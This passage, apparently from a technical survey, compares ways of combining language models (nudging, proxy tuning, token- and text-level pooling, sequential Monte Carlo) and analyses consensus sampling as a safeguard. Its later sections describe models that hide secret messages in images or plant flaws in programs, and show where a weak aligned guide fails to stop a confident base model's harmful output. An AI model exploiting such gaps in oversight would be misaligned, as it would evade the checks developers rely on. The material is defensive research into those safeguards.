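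The switch also preserves L's knowledge without needing S. In the earlier example of a rare technical term, L gave the correct term a probability of 0.9, so L would write it regardless of T's prediction. But if L gave the correct term 0.35 and each of several wrong terms less, T would take over and probably write the common wrong word.

Fei and colleagues tested three model families, all long out of date. The scores are average percentages over eleven tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

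| | Llama 2, 70 and 7 billion | Gemma 2, 27 and 2 billion | OLMo, 7 and 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| L alone | 33.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| T alone | 42.5 | 55.7 | 31.3 |
| Nudging | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
| Large model tuned directly | 56.7 | 74.4 | 39.2 |

T supplied only about 10% of the tokens in most tests. On smaller samples, nudging beat proxy tuning by 5 to 10 points, and it beat averaging the two models' probabilities by similar margins. The comparison puts proxy tuning at some disadvantage, because it could choose only tokens that were in the top 100 of all three models.

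As with proxy tuning, some of the gain comes from better instruction following. But in one test, which asks for the last letters of several words, the Gemma 2 models scored 6.7% (L) and 4.7% (T) alone, while the combination scored 86.0%. T presumably got the combination to work step by step, and L could then carry out the steps.

The results were worse when tuning had taught T more than style. Llama 3's small tuned model solved 73.3% of arithmetic word problems alone, but when it was used to nudge the 70-billion-parameter base model, the combination solved only 68.5%. Fei and colleagues point out that Llama 3's tuning included a lot of mathematics and code. In such cases, L can assign high probability to a poor line of reasoning that T would have avoided.

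### Guides that help and guides that hurt

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, tested nudging on nine pairs of newer models and found that its effect depends heavily on the pair. The table shows the share of 100 arithmetic word problems that each of four pairs solved. The last two columns show the results of attempts to improve on nudging.

| L | Guide (T) | L alone | Nudging | Nudging with a 15% cap | Blending |
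|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 1B | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

A guide that helps on one task can hurt on another. Using Gemma as the guide raised Llama's arithmetic score from 0.11 to 0.59 but lowered its score on misleading questions from 0.58 to 0.45.

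Pairs in which the guide intervened more often tended to do worse, especially when it supplied over 20% of the tokens. The correlation was statistically significant on three of the six tests. Gan and colleagues explain that a bad token from the guide, such as a plus sign where the problem needs a minus, makes L's predictions uncertain again, which triggers another intervention by the same poor guide. Nine pairs are too few to rule out other causes, such as differences in how well the base models' probabilities reflect their accuracy.

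Limiting the number of interventions doesn't solve the problem. When the program rejected all guidance after the guide had supplied 15% of the tokens, every pair in the table did worse, including one in which the guide supplied only about 10% on average. Interventions probably cluster at the start of an answer, so a running limit would cut off the guide when it is most useful.

Gan and colleagues' own remedy, BlendIn, replaces the switch with a linear pool whenever L's highest probability is below 0.4. Let p_L and p_T be the two models' highest probabilities, and let y be T's most likely token. The weight on T is

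w = p_T / (p_L + p_T) + 0.1 · L(y),

up to a maximum of one, and the program writes the most likely token under w · T + (1 − w) · L. A confident guide gets more weight than a hesitant one, and T gets a small bonus if L also finds its choice plausible.

Blending often chooses the same token as nudging. Suppose each model gives the other's top token almost no probability. T's top token then scores p_T² / (p_L + p_T) and L's scores p_L² / (p_L + p_T), so the more confident model's token scores higher. Since blending happens only when p_L is below 0.4, that will usually be T's token, which nudging would also choose. If the threshold were 0.6 in the running example, blending would give A 0.38, B 0.18 and C 0.44, and greedy decoding would still choose T's top token, C. The formula also treats confidence as a sign of quality, so it can't prevent a confidently wrong guide from determining the output.

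The measured gains are correspondingly small. Gan and colleagues report improvements of up to 50%, but that figure is a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 on 100 prompts. On the full test sets, the gains over nudging were between 0 and 0.02, well within the margins of error. Some of the scores are also hard to reconcile. With Llama guiding Gemma, nudging scored 0.10 on 100 prompts from XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound alarming, but 0.90 on the full set, a difference too large to be due to chance.

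*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) found that a guide can also reduce accuracy by interfering with when the model stops writing. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 79.0% of arithmetic word problems alone but 27.7% with guidance from Qwen3-8B. In 61.3% of all its answers, the combination reached the correct number and then kept writing until it ended on a different one. Guidance from Llama 3.1 8B interfered with stopping just as often but reduced accuracy only to 76.1%, so how often a guide interfered didn't predict how much accuracy fell.

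### Confident and harmful

Nudging predictably fails on safety when L is confident in a harmful token, because T's probabilities are then ignored. Suppose L gives the harmful answer B a probability of 0.90 in the running example and the other two 0.05 each, while S and T stay the same. The equally weighted linear pool lowers B to 0.46, and the geometric pool and proxy tuning both lower it to about 0.30. Nudging leaves it at 0.90. The switch is also abrupt. With γ at 0.4, L writes B if B is its most likely answer at 0.41, but T takes over if that probability is 0.39.

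Catching a harmful token to which L assigns probability 0.90 would require raising the threshold γ above 0.90. T would then also take over at many harmless tokens where L's predictions are better.

Fei and colleagues give a harmless example of how this happens. The prompt began with "You are a helpful assistant" and asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. The nudged Gemma 2 model replied, "You are a helpful assistant." After the guide supplied the first word, L's confidence was high enough for it to copy the rest from the prompt, so the guide could not correct it.

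Some evidence suggests the failure is uncommon in ordinary base models. On open-ended requests that included a set of safety prompts, GPT-4o rated nudged models about as highly for safety as directly tuned ones. A base model is often unsure how to begin an answer, and the beginning matters most. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made untuned models begin their replies to 330 harmful requests with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. So a few words from T can be enough, provided L is unsure at the start.

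Other results suggest that the danger is real. Fei and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 missed up to a fifth of the tokens that tuning had changed most, and in most tests they used lower thresholds, which would miss more. These figures come from mathematics, general knowledge and everyday requests, so the proportion could differ for harmful requests. Qi and colleagues compared tuned and untuned models at each token of existing harmful answers and found that the two differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. So if L confidently begins a harmful answer, T may continue it when it takes over.

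Specialist training could make L confident even where its output is harmful. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan and colleagues argue that a model trained on code may write a harmful program without its confidence ever falling below the threshold. They tested a code model on 351 programming prompts, and 18% of its programs were insecure. Nudging reduced this to 17%, and BlendIn left it at 18%. Their own method, which adjusts L's internal activations when the start of an answer looks unsafe, reduced it to 14%.

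This fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because the paper doesn't report how often L was confident when it wrote insecure code, and the guide may not have detected the flaws either. Nudging did slightly better elsewhere, raising the share of safe responses from 92% to 95% for a mathematics model and from 99% to 100% for a medical one.

An alternative is to bring in T when the models disagree. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) does this with a small safety-trained model, measuring disagreement as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. In the example where L gives B 0.90, that distance is 0.88 out of a possible 1, so the program would probably intervene. It would probably also intervene on the rare technical term, where L is right and T lacks the relevant knowledge, because the distance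 there is 0.90. Comparing T with S would separate the two cases, as it does in proxy tuning, but would require running a third model.

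## Pooling whole texts instead of single tokens

Nudging and the logit methods all work one token at a time, but users read whole answers. A developer who pools L with T presumably wants to pool their complete answers, with x in the formulas standing for a whole text. The proofs behind emulated fine-tuning and realignment also concern whole texts. Nobody can add up the pooled values of every possible text, so decoders pool single tokens instead, and Mitchell and colleagues renormalise at each step.

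### Why the two pools differ

Suppose two models each assign probability 0.5 to a and 0.5 to b as the first token, and agree about what follows b. After a, the first model gives c probability 0.9 and d 0.1, while the second gives c 0.1 and d 0.9. The table shows their equally weighted geometric pool, calculated token by token and over whole texts.

| Text | First model | Second model | Token-level pool | Text-level pool |
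|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then c | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| a, then d | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 |

The token-level pool gives b a probability of 0.5 because both models do. The text-level pool takes the geometric average of the two models' probabilities for each complete text, which gives 0.15, 0.15 and 0.50. These add up to 0.80, so b gets 0.50/0.80, or 0.625.

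The difference arises because geometric pooling lacks the marginalisation property. A first token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that begin with it. For a, the geometric average of the two models' sums is 0.5, but the sum of the geometric averages for the individual texts is 0.3. The second figure is always smaller unless both models divide the token's probability among its continuations in the same proportions.

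In general, the text-level pool gives the next token x a probability proportional to

G(x) · V(x),

where G(x) is the geometric average of the models' next-token probabilities and V(x) adds up the geometric averages for everything that could follow x. Here V is 0.6 for a and 1 for b. Token-level pooling leaves out V, so it ignores how much the models will disagree later.

Programs that force a model's output into a fixed format make the same mistake. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes three binary digits at random and must produce exactly one 1. The three valid outputs should each have a probability of 1/3. If the program only blocks digits that would make a valid output impossible, 100 gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each, because two valid outputs begin with 0 and only one begins with 1. *The Parser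 Already Knows* (2026) gives the remedy of weighting each token by the probability that a valid text will follow. In a pool, V plays the role of this probability.

### What this means for safety

Let the first model be L and the second T, and suppose that "a, then c" is a harmful answer. The token-level pool gives it a probability of 0.25 and the text-level pool 0.19. If the models disagreed even more after a, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the token-level pool would still give the harmful answer 0.25, but the text-level pool would give it 0.08. A token-level pool cannot take later disagreement into account when it picks an early token, so it can only compromise between the models' predictions once they disagree.

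The earlier bound on a geometric pool's harm therefore applies only to the text-level pool. With L(H) = 0.45, T(H) = 0.05 and Z = 0.80, the bound is 0.19, and the token-level pool's harm exceeds it.

Proxy tuning has a related problem. Suppose all three models assign a and b a probability of 0.5 each, and T and S agree about what follows b. After a, the harmful continuation has a probability of 0.9 in L, 0.5 in S and 0.05 in T. The ratio T/S is 0.1 for the harmful continuation and 1.9 for the harmless one.

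| | Opening with a | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| L alone | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| L × T / S, token by token | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| L × T / S, whole texts | 0.22 | 0.07 |

If tuning reached its optimum, the last row is also what developers would get by tuning L directly with the same reward. The token-level rule doesn't change the opening's probability because T and S give it the same probability. That is right for S, which would write the harmful and harmless continuations equally often, so its average ratio is 1. But L would write the harmful one nine times out of ten, so its average ratio is 0.28. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, a forum post, explains the general problem. When two outcomes are merged into one, the update for the merged outcome is an average weighted by the prior probabilities, so it doesn't carry over to someone with a different prior.

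Whole-text pooling is not always safer, though, because differences in how the models word a refusal can again lower the pooled probability of refusing. Suppose L and T both refuse with probability 0.9 and begin every refusal with "I". L then splits its refusals 0.9 to 0.1 between two wordings, while T splits them 0.1 to 0.9. With the remaining probability of 0.1, each model gives the same harmful answer, word for word. Token-level pooling keeps the probability of that answer at 0.10, but whole-text pooling raises it to 0.16.

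For the same reason, text-level geometric pools favour short answers. Each token on which the models disagree multiplies a text's value by a number below one. If that number averages 0.98 per token, 200 extra tokens divide an answer's value by about 57. The pool may therefore rank a curt reply above a thorough one just because it gives the models fewer tokens to disagree on.

### Evidence about whole texts

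The level of pooling also determines which evidence the external Bayesian axiom covers. A token-level geometric pool satisfies the axiom for a score that multiplies next-token probabilities, but can violate it for a filter that judges finished answers. Suppose a filter rejects "a, then c" in the first example. Filtering the token-level pool gives "a" a probability of 0.33. Filtering each model first, so that its next-token probabilities account for the rejection, and then pooling token by token gives "a" a probability of 0.23. The text-level pool gives 0.23 whether the filter is applied before or after pooling.

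Pooling theory has a precedent for token-level pools. Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, studied groups that pool their opinions about several variables in sequence, each conditional on the ones before. Their geometric pools handle evidence correctly at each step, but the result depends on the order of the variables, and n variables can be ordered in n! ways. For text, reading order is an obvious choice.

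Faria and Smith think the case for pooling the joint distribution is weak, because members can be expert on some variables and not on others. They let each member's weight depend on the values of earlier variables. In a decoder, a developer could then give T more weight after the text turns to a dangerous subject, which a single set of weights for whole texts doesn't allow. Varying the weights this way would not restore the foresight that V provides.

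### Linear pools and changing weights

Linear pools have the marginalisation property, so the probability of an opening is the same whether one averages openings or complete texts. Later tokens are more complicated, because by then the text already written is evidence about which model is writing. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem by Raiffa that gives the correct adjustment. If L starts with weight w and the text so far is y, L's weight for the next token should be

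w · L(y) / (w · L(y) + (1 − w) · T(y)).

Elkin and Pettigrew defend this kind of change with an example of two people whose opinions about a racehorse are equally expert. One thought it very likely that the horse had won the day before, and the other thought it very unlikely. Once they learn that it did win, the first person's opinion deserves more weight.

With fixed weights, the token-level and text-level linear pools agree only in special cases, such as when both models gave the text so far the same probability. Sampling from the text-level pool means choosing a model once and using it to write the whole answer, while sampling from a token-level pool with fixed weights means choosing again at every token.

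For safety, correctly adjusting the weights can be worse than leaving them fixed. Suppose an answer begins with a harmful opening to which L gave probability 0.40 and T gave 0.02. If the weights start equal, L's weight rises to 0.95, so T has little influence on the rest of the answer, just when a developer would want it to have more. Fixed weights keep T's weight at one half for the next token, which might steer the answer away from harm, but the result is then no longer the average of the two models' distributions over whole answers.

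### Physicists and authors

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, tested how much the two kinds of pool can differ. They used GPT-2 with two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two distributions should favour people who are both physicists and authors.

They searched for 200 completions that scored high under the token-level product, then rescored each one by multiplying the probabilities of the whole text under the two prompts. They compared both sets of scores with a reference, the probabilities GPT-2 gives the same completions after "My favorite physicist and author is". The text-level scores had a correlation of 0.958 with this reference, while the token-level scores had a correlation of 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

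The token-level product gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." Words such as "a" and "my" are likely after both prompts, so they get high probability at the first step even though they seldom lead to a text that is likely under both. Renormalising after "a" then removes the penalty that the full text should receive for not being likely under both prompts.

The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the search kept only completions with high token-level scores, and those scores may have varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. GPT-2 is also long out of date, and the experiment used only one pair of prompts. But the error is in the direction the theory predicts.

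### Sequential Monte Carlo

Nobody can compute V exactly for long texts, but a program can approximate the text-level pool by writing several texts at once and keeping track of what renormalisation discards. Chan and colleagues do this with sequential Monte Carlo, a standard statistical method for sampling from distributions over sequences. For a geometric pool it works as follows:

1. Start with M empty texts, called particles, each with a weight of 1.
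2. Extend each particle by one token, drawn from the token-level pool.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by the sum of the geometric averages before renormalisation.
4. If the weights have become too uneven, draw M particles from the current ones in proportion to their weights, allowing repeats, and give them all equal weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every text has ended, then choose one in proportion to its weight.

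If the first example is run with ten particles, about five begin with a and five with b. At the next step, the geometric averages after a add up to 0.6, so those five particles have a total weight of 3. The particles that began with b keep a total weight of 5. Choosing a particle in proportion to its weight gives b a probability of about 5/8, the text-level value. With one particle, the weight has no effect, and the method reduces to token-level pooling.

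As the number of particles M grows, the result converges to the exact text-level pool. The number needed can be very large, because it grows exponentially with the divergence of the text-level pool from the distribution that proposes the texts. The method also can't respond to a disagreement between the models until some particles have reached it. It then shifts weight to particles that took another path, if there are any. If both models give a risky opening a probability of 0.99, all ten of ten particles will take that opening more than 90% of the time, leaving no alternative to shift weight to.

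*Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) presents another way to score longer stretches of text. L generates several possible continuations, each several tokens long, and the program keeps those with the highest total of log T − log S over the text so far. It repeats this until the answers are complete, then returns the one with the highest total. T and S never alter L's next-token probabilities, so every token still comes from L's own distribution. However, the axioms for pools don't carry over to this method, because it searches L's own texts for a high implicit reward instead of sampling from L × T / S.

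### A family of rules and what each one minimises

Sequential Monte Carlo works for other rules too, and Chan and colleagues apply it to the power means, which they call generalised means. They show that each order r minimises a different measure of distance from the members. For most orders the measure is the α-divergence,

D(P‖Pᵢ) = (1 − Σ P(x)^α · Pᵢ(x)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)), with α = 1 − r.

The proof sets the derivative of the weighted sum to zero, which requires P(x)^(−r) · Σ wᵢPᵢ(x)^r to be the same for every text x. P(x) must therefore be proportional to (Σ wᵢPᵢ(x)^r)^(1/r), the power mean of order r. Koliander and colleagues had already proved this for probability densities. Up to constant factors, the main cases are:

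| Order r | Pool before normalising | Distance from member Pᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | log of the largest P(x)/Pᵢ(x) |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | Σ (P(x) − Pᵢ(x))² / Pᵢ(x) |
| 0 | Geometric mean | Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Pᵢ(x)) |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | Σ Pᵢ(x) log(Pᵢ(x)/P(x)) |
| 2 | Root mean square | Σ (Pᵢ(x) − P(x))² / P(x) |
| +∞ | Maximum | log of the largest Pᵢ(x)/P(x) |

For finite orders, the pool minimises the weighted sum of these distances. The minimum and maximum rules instead minimise the largest distance from any member. The minimum rule also has a safety guarantee that consensus sampling relies on.

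When the order r is zero or below, any member can veto a text by giving it probability zero, while at orders above zero a text is ruled out only if every member gives it probability zero. Chan and colleagues call the rules with a veto consensus-seeking. The order also determines how the text so far changes each member's influence, because after a partial text y, the power mean formula gives member i a weight proportional to wᵢ · Pᵢ(y)^r. If L gives the harmful opening probability 0.40 and T gives it 0.02, equal initial weights leave L with 0.95 of the weight at order 1, 0.50 at order 0 and 0.05 at order −1. A rule of negative order therefore shifts weight toward the model that gave the opening a lower probability, which is what a developer would want if T is the cautious one.

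### Results on tasks

Chan and colleagues compared four rules on five tasks, using 100 questions from each. In the main tests they pooled two prompts for the same model, with equal weights and ten particles. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in per cent correct:

| Task | Better prompt alone | Minimum | Geometric | Linear | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
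| Writing database queries | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| Producing data in a set format | 86.1 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 46.8 |

They ran the same tests on Qwen2.5 and Phi-4. Across the fifteen combinations of model and task, the geometric pool beat the linear pool fourteen times and tied once. It beat the better of the two prompts only eight times, and never on multiple-choice knowledge. So the evidence that geometric pooling beats linear pooling is stronger than the evidence that pooling beats choosing a good prompt.

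Theory explains why averaging did badly. A text-level linear pool's chance of a correct answer, like its chance of a harmful one, is the weighted average of its members' chances, so it can't exceed the better member's. A geometric pool's chance can exceed the better member's when the members agree on right answers and make different mistakes. The gains came mostly on questions that both prompts sometimes got right.

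The linear results also give a rough check on the experiment. For Phi-4 on arithmetic, the two prompts scored 15.4% and 5.3%, so the linear pool should have scored about 10%, but it scored 3.9%. In the table above, the linear pool's 39.3% on database queries is above the theoretical maximum. Differences of two or three points between rules are therefore weak evidence.

Using more particles brought the samples closer to the text-level pool, with most of the improvement reached by 10 to 25 particles. Closer samples usually meant more correct answers under the minimum and geometric rules, but not under the linear and maximum rules. When Phi-4 sorted words, text-level pooling improved modestly on token-level pooling. It raised the geometric rule's score from 26.2% to 28.5% and the minimum rule's from 26.6% to 29.0%, with overlapping margins of error.

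When Chan and colleagues left out step 4 of the algorithm, the minimum rule's scores changed by less than a point. A developer could therefore use a token-level pool to generate ten complete answers, weight each one by what renormalisation discarded, and choose among them.

Llama took 0.33 seconds to produce one formatted answer on its own, 1.93 seconds with a token-level pool, 4.62 seconds with ten particles and 19.54 seconds with 75. None of the tests measured harmful answers or paired an untuned model with an aligned one, so only theory supports the safety benefit of text-level pooling so far.

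### The vocabulary changes the pool

A token-level pool also depends on how the models divide text into tokens. If the vocabulary in the first example had single tokens for "ac" and "ad", the first step would have three options, and the token-level pool would give b a probability of 0.625 instead of 0.5, even though neither model's probabilities for the finished texts would have changed. With longer tokens, a geometric pool takes account of more of the models' disagreement at each step.

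Developers can pool models with different vocabularies byte by byte, but bytes are even shorter than tokens, so this should move a geometric pool further from the text-level result. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) gives exact and approximate ways to convert a model from tokens to smaller units, and Chan and colleagues use the approximate one to pool models from different developers. Sequential Monte Carlo can then correct for the disagreement that byte-by-byte pooling ignores, but it is slow, taking 76 to 155 seconds per answer with ten particles.

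Hayase and colleagues averaged the byte probabilities of three small models with fixed equal weights, which takes much less computation. The pool beat the three models' average score on all seven tests and the best single model on five. This doesn't contradict the ceiling on linear pools, which applies only if the weights are updated as the text proceeds.

Careful conversion matters because a model's opinion can depend on where a token ends. Hayase and colleagues point out that the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gives " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello". If the text already contains "Hello wor" as two tokens, it gives "ld" only about 0.0005. The word was never split there in training, since the model's vocabulary has a single token for it. A pool that switched models in the middle of a word could therefore give an obvious continuation almost no probability.

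Even an exact conversion can't undo the vocabulary's effect on what a model learned in training. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) finds that models give a string significantly more probability if it is a single token than if it is split, and that this effect grows during training. The evidence comes mostly from small English models. If the effect holds more widely, two models trained on the same text with different vocabularies would assign some strings different probabilities for reasons unrelated to knowledge or values, and a geometric pool would penalize every text containing those strings for the difference.

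## Consensus sampling: answering only where models agree

The pooling rules described so far always produce an answer, even when the models have almost nothing in common. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose an algorithm that may decline to answer, which lets them prove a limit on how often it gives a harmful answer. It works on whole answers, so it avoids the errors of token-level pooling. It only needs to sample answers from each model and compute the probability each model assigns to any answer.

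Consensus sampling is mainly meant to address harm that nobody can detect by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary picture or a flaw planted in a long program. A model that hides messages gives its doctored pictures much higher probability than an ordinary model does, so comparing the two models' probabilities can reveal this kind of harm.

### The algorithm

Let k be the number of models, s the number that the developer assumes to be safe, without having to know which, and R the maximum number of attempts. The algorithm works as follows:

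1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a complete answer y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.
3. If y is not accepted, return to step 1. After R rejections, abstain.

If every model gives y the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the program always accepts. If k is 3, s is 2, and only one model gives y much probability, the ratio is close to 0.

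In one round, the chance of drawing y is the average of all k probabilities for y. Multiplying by the ratio cancels that average, so the round returns y with probability m(y), the average of the s smallest of those probabilities. Let Z be the sum of m(y) over all possible answers. The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, and when it does answer, its answers follow the distribution m(y)/Z.

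### The two guarantees

The safety theorem covers any set H of harmful answers. The probability that the algorithm returns an answer in H is at most R times the average of the s lowest harm rates among the k models.

The proof is short. The chance of returning y within R rounds is at most R · m(y). Since m(y) averages the s smallest probabilities, it is at most the average over any fixed group of s models, including the s models with the lowest harm rates. Summing over H gives the theorem. The proof works for any set H, so nobody has to define harm. The other k − s models can have any distributions, even ones an attacker chose.

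The abstention theorem needs a safe majority, s > k/2, and a measure of agreement. The overlap of a group of models is the sum, over all answers, of the lowest probability that any member gives to the answer. It is 1 for identical models and 0 if no answer is possible under all of them. Take any s models and, among them, the k − s + 1 models with the largest overlap, Δ. The probability of abstaining is then at most

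(1 − Δ/s)^R.

The proof relies on the smaller group leaving out only s − 1 of the k models. The group must therefore include at least one of the s models that give y the least probability. This means the s-th smallest probability for y is at least the group's minimum. Since m(y) is at least 1/s of that probability, Z is at least Δ/s. With three models, two of which are safe and overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 35% after ten rounds and 0.5% after fifty.

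Kalai and colleagues tried the algorithm on an image generator, with 30 prompts and k = 3. Two of the sources were the ordinary generator, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return a doctored image a third of the time. With s = 2, the algorithm never returned one, and it abstained on 37% of prompts at R = 1 and none at R = 4. The two safe sources overlapped completely because they were the same model, but two separately trained models would not overlap completely.

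### One capable model and one aligned model

With only L and T, k is 2 and s is 1, so m(y) is the smaller of L(y) and T(y). Without a safe majority the abstention theorem doesn't apply, but the exact formula (1 − Z)^R does, and Z is simply the overlap of L and T. In the running example:

| | A: skilled, acceptable | B: skilled, harmful | C: clumsy, harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 |
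| T | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Renormalised | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 1 |

A is three times as likely as C, compared with 1.5 times in the equally weighted geometric pool, and B is less than half as likely as in that pool. Proxy tuning still does better on both measures, but it has no comparable guarantee.

The number of rounds determines how close the algorithm comes to the last row.

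| R | Abstains | A | B | C | Limit on B from the safety theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

For large R a second limit is tighter. The smaller of L(y) and T(y) is never above T(y), so after renormalising, the harm is at most

T(H) / Z,

however many rounds the program runs. In the example this is 0.02/0.42, or 0.05. The geometric pool's harm bound also divides by a normaliser, but its numerator includes L's harm as well as T's. Here the same argument works with L in place of T, so the safer model sets the limit even if the developer is wrong about which one that is.

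### What a weak model can certify

Dividing by the overlap makes the second limit weak when the models diverge, even over harmless details. In the earlier example, two models each gave a harmful answer probability 0.10 but preferred different wordings of a refusal. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is 0.10 for the harmful answer and 0.02 for each wording, so the overlap is 0.14. Renormalising raises the harmful answer's probability to 0.71, compared with 0.27 under the geometric pool. With R = 1 and no renormalising, it stays at 0.10 and the algorithm abstains 86% of the time.

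A much stronger L reduces the overlap for a better reason, because it writes answers that T could not. The algorithm returns any answer y with probability at most R · T(y). If T would write a certain proof one time in a million, ten rounds will produce it at most ten times in a million, however much probability L gives it. Raising R raises this cap, but also raises the limit on harm by the same factor. T can therefore certify little more than a choice among answers it might have given itself.

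The rare technical term shows the drawback. It had probability 0.9 in L and 0.001 in T, and the renormalised minimum gives it only about 0.01. Abstaining doesn't help much, because with R = 1 the program abstains 90% of the time and nearly all of its answers are still the wrong word.

But the same cap also blocks dangerous details that T can't identify as dangerous, as long as T is unlikely to write them. If the term is instead such a detail, the minimum rule cuts its probability to 0.01, whereas proxy tuning left it at 0.9.

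### Axioms, and what abstaining adds

The renormalised minimum preserves unanimity, since the smaller of P and P is P. Whenever a pool exists, it also preserves zeros, and each model has a veto because any output it gives zero probability gets zero in the pool. The refusal example shows that the renormalised minimum fails eventwise independence.

It also fails both Bayesian axioms. In the earlier test with opinions of 0.8 and 0.2, pooling before updating gives 0.80, updating both opinions before pooling gives 0.89, and updating only the 0.8 opinion before pooling gives 0.77. Updating changes each model's normaliser by a different factor, which can change which model assigns the smaller probability.

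Even with a list of banned answers, the result depends on whether the ban comes before or after pooling. Banning B after pooling L and T gives A a probability of 0.75, but banning it in each model first gives A 0.65. Any weighted product of the models' probabilities would give the same result in either order.

The rule gives the best possible worst-case guarantee in place of these axioms. Whichever answers are harmful, its probability of giving one is at most 1/Z times the average probability in any group of s models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no rule that always answers can guarantee a smaller factor. Only m(y)/Z achieves 1/Z, because any other distribution gives some answer a probability above m(y)/Z, and that answer could be the harmful one. In the running example, 1/Z is 2.4, while the geometric pool gives B six times T's probability.

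An ordinary pool has to divide by Z because its probabilities must sum to one. An algorithm that can abstain doesn't have to assign the missing probability to any answer, so its harm is guaranteed to be at most R times that of the safest models, even when the overlap is almost zero.

If the developer is confident that T is the safe model, T can answer whenever the algorithm would abstain. This adds at most T(H), so total harm stays within (R + 1) · T(H) and the user always gets an answer. Using T this way reduces skill, however. With R = 1 in the running example, B has probability 0.03, but A and C are about equally likely, at 0.47 and 0.49.

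### Copyright protection

The minimum rule appeared earlier in work on copyright. Vyas and colleagues pooled two models trained on separate halves of the data, using the geometric pool to limit average divergence and the renormalised minimum to limit worst-case divergence. Their standard, near access-freeness, requires that no output be more than 2^b times as likely as it would be under a model that never saw the copyrighted work. The minimum rule meets this standard with b = −log₂ Z, again because renormalising divides by the overlap, Z.

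They also described a sampler much like consensus sampling. It draws from a model trained on all the data and rejects any output to which this model assigns a far higher probability than either model trained on half the data does. They tested it on an image generator that had memorised two pictures. The sampler rejected 3.5% of the generator's images, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy.

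Guarantees of this kind work better against copying than against ordinary harm. In a token-level test with small language models, Vyas and colleagues found an average b of about 0.23 per token, against an entropy of 3.2. Over 200 tokens, that allows a factor of about fifty trillion. Their rough method of calculation puts the probability that a safe model would reproduce a given 200-token passage by chance near 10⁻¹⁹⁴, so the factor hardly matters for copying. But if T gives a harmful answer one time in a thousand, the same factor leaves no protection against that answer.

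Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that the renormalised minimum can reproduce a memorised text with certainty. Suppose one model always returns the text for some prompt, while the other gives it a probability of one in a billion. The smaller of the two probabilities is a billionth for that text and zero for everything else, so renormalising gives the text probability 1. This is consistent with the bound, because the overlap is also a billionth. Consensus sampling with R = 3 would return the text about three times in a billion and otherwise abstain.

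A token-level geometric pool also copies training data. In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) overtrained pairs of models on separate data until the models reproduced it verbatim. The researchers compared fixed equal weights with adaptive weights that depend on the text so far. The adaptive rule gives more weight to whichever model gave that text less probability, so neither model can dominate for long. The table gives the length in characters of the longest exact copies, averaged over the worst 5% of outputs. It shows a range because each pair had two training sets.

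| Task | Single model | Equal weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 1,394–1,470 | 273–285 | 68–70 |
| Mathematics abstracts | 1,398–1,571 | 163–342 | 49–56 |
| Stories | 1,142–1,316 | 31–37 | 26–28 |

The quality of the code and stories hardly changed. At each token, the fixed-weight pool doesn't account for how unlikely the earlier text was under one of the models, and the adaptive weights partly correct this.

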